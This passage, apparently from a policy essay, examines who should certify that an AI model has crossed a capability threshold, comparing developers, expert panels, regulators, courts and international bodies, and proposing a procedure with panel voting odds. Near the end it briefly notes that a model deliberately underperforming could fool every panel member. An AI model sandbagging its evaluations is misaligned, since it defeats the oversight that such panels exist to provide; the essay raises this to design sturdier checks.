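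Aguilera Briones does not add up the ratings, because a total would hide the weakness a user needs to know about. The charter definition, on which Microsoft's licence once depended, scores no higher than "partial" on any criterion. The framework does not rate the $100 billion test, but that test should score low for breadth, since one popular product could meet it.

A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, whether there is any outside check or appeal, and who may revise it. In this audit, a company's definition is not presumed wrong just because the company profits from it. In the Microsoft contract, OpenAI at first wrote the definition, had money at stake and certified the result. The panel moved part of the certification outside OpenAI. Under OpenAI's safety framework, its leadership makes the final decision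 on whether a model has reached a dangerous level, with advice from an internal group. Anthropic also certifies its own models, but it publishes risk reports and a log of changes, and says it wants independent review.

The five families of definition led to conflicting verdicts on the claim that AGI has arrived, partly because the claim uses a well-educated adult as the benchmark without specifying how to make the comparison. A system can pass if the person making the claim selects the tasks, but fail if it has to match the adult across all mental abilities. Aguilera Briones concludes only that nobody can settle the claim publicly until someone fixes the definition, the tasks and the method of certification, not that the claim is false.

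Aguilera Briones wrote the criteria and the claim and did all the scoring, and no one else has tested whether they would give the same ratings. Some of the evidence is also out of date. The skill-learning verdict relied on a best competition score of 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which newer models have far surpassed. A drafter could use the audit without the ratings. The audit is more reliable because most of its answers are facts that another person can look up, such as who appoints a panel.

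### Who could decide

| Decider | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Highest, as it sees unreleased models | Lowest | Days | None, unless a law or contract adds one |
| Expert panel | High, if it has full access | Depends on who appoints and pays it | Weeks | Only if its rules allow one |
| Regulator | Depends on its budget and staff | Better, but open to political pressure | Weeks or months | Usually to a court |
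| Court | Low, so it relies on expert witnesses | Usually high | Years | To a higher court |
| International body | Can borrow experts from its members | Not tied to one company, but governments lobby it | Days if one official can act, otherwise years | Usually weak |

There are good reasons to require a developer to report its test results but let someone else decide whether they meet the threshold. Of the possible deciders, only the developer can notice a new ability on the day it appears, but it also has an interest in the outcome.

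Finance has a better model for an expert panel than the one OpenAI and Microsoft announced. Credit default swaps are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, so buyers and sellers can gain or lose huge sums depending on what counts as a default. Since 2009, standing committees of 15 financial firms have decided what counts. Market participants can put a question to a committee, and if fewer than 12 members agree on the answer, outside reviewers decide. On 1 March 2012, the European committee ruled that Greece's debt restructuring had not yet triggered the contracts. Eight days later, after Greece moved to force unwilling bondholders to take part, the committee ruled that the restructuring had triggered them.

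Those committees work quickly because they exist before a dispute begins and don't have to wait for the borrower to admit that it has defaulted. But many members have a conflict of interest because they trade the contracts they rule on. An AI panel might have worse conflicts, since many of the people who best understand advanced models work for a developer, used to work for one or hold shares in one.

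Unlike a private panel, a regulator can demand access to a model, keep the details secret and impose duties on a company that never agreed to them. The European Commission already has the power to designate individual models. But a government that regards a developer as a national champion may press the regulator to find that its model falls just short of the threshold.

Courts are too slow to decide whether the threshold has been met, as Musk's lawsuits illustrate. They are better suited to reviewing a regulator's decision, because a judge can decide whether the regulator followed its procedure and had reasonable evidence without becoming an expert on AI.

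A treaty may need an international body to declare the threshold met, since a government is unlikely to accept a rival's word that the rival's own laboratory has reached it. Such a body can act fast and still lose trust, as the World Health Organization (WHO) did in 2009. In May of that year it removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths. The next month it declared swine flu a pandemic, which triggered vaccine contracts that several governments had signed in advance. The WHO said that severity had never been part of its formal definition, but critics suspected that it had made a pandemic easier to declare, and some of its advisers turned out to have had ties to drug companies.

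### A procedure for declaring, contesting and revising

A law can give each part of the decision to the institution that does it best. Suppose a safety law applies to any model that can take over a hospital's network, as shown by a published test. The time limits below are illustrative.

1. The regulator appoints a panel for fixed terms before any case arises, pays it from a levy on all developers and publishes its members' financial interests.
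2. A developer must report a result at or near the threshold within three days. The regulator or an outside tester can also open a case, so a developer cannot prevent one by keeping quiet.
3. The developer may not release the model while the case is open. The panel has 30 days to test it, with full access, and to publish its vote and reasons without the dangerous details.
4. The regulator decides within another 15 days and must explain any departure from the panel's view. If it misses the deadline, the threshold counts as met.
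5. The developer, or whoever opened the case, has 14 days to appeal. A second panel hears disputes about the tests, and a court hears disputes about law and procedure. The duties stay in force during the appeal unless the court suspends them.

The number of votes the panel needs should depend on which mistake would do more harm. Suppose it has five members, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being right.

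| Votes needed to declare the threshold met | Chance of declaring it when the model has crossed it | Chance of declaring it when the model has not |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 99% | 26% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 6% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.03% |

For the hospital test, two votes may be enough, because a false alarm delays a product while a miss could kill patients. A contract that moves billions of dollars should require at least three votes. Real panels will do worse than the table suggests, since members who see the same misleading test will tend to make the same mistake. A model that deliberately underperforms could fool all five members, so they should not all rely on the same set of tests.

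The parties to a private contract can use an arbitrator in place of the regulator, but they should let either side open a case. They should also set a date on which the disputed rights end even if the threshold hasn't been declared met, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in October 2025 for rights to research methods. Each side has less to gain from disputing the definition when that date is close.

Changes to the threshold or its test need their own rules, because whoever makes them can change which models qualify. The regulator could review the threshold every year, publish any proposed change with its reasons and give developers three months to object. A new version should apply only to cases opened after it takes effect, so that nobody can move the threshold once they know a model's score. The regulator should also run the old and new tests on the same few models and publish both sets of results,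 so that readers can tell whether a rise in the number of models over the threshold came from better models or an easier test.
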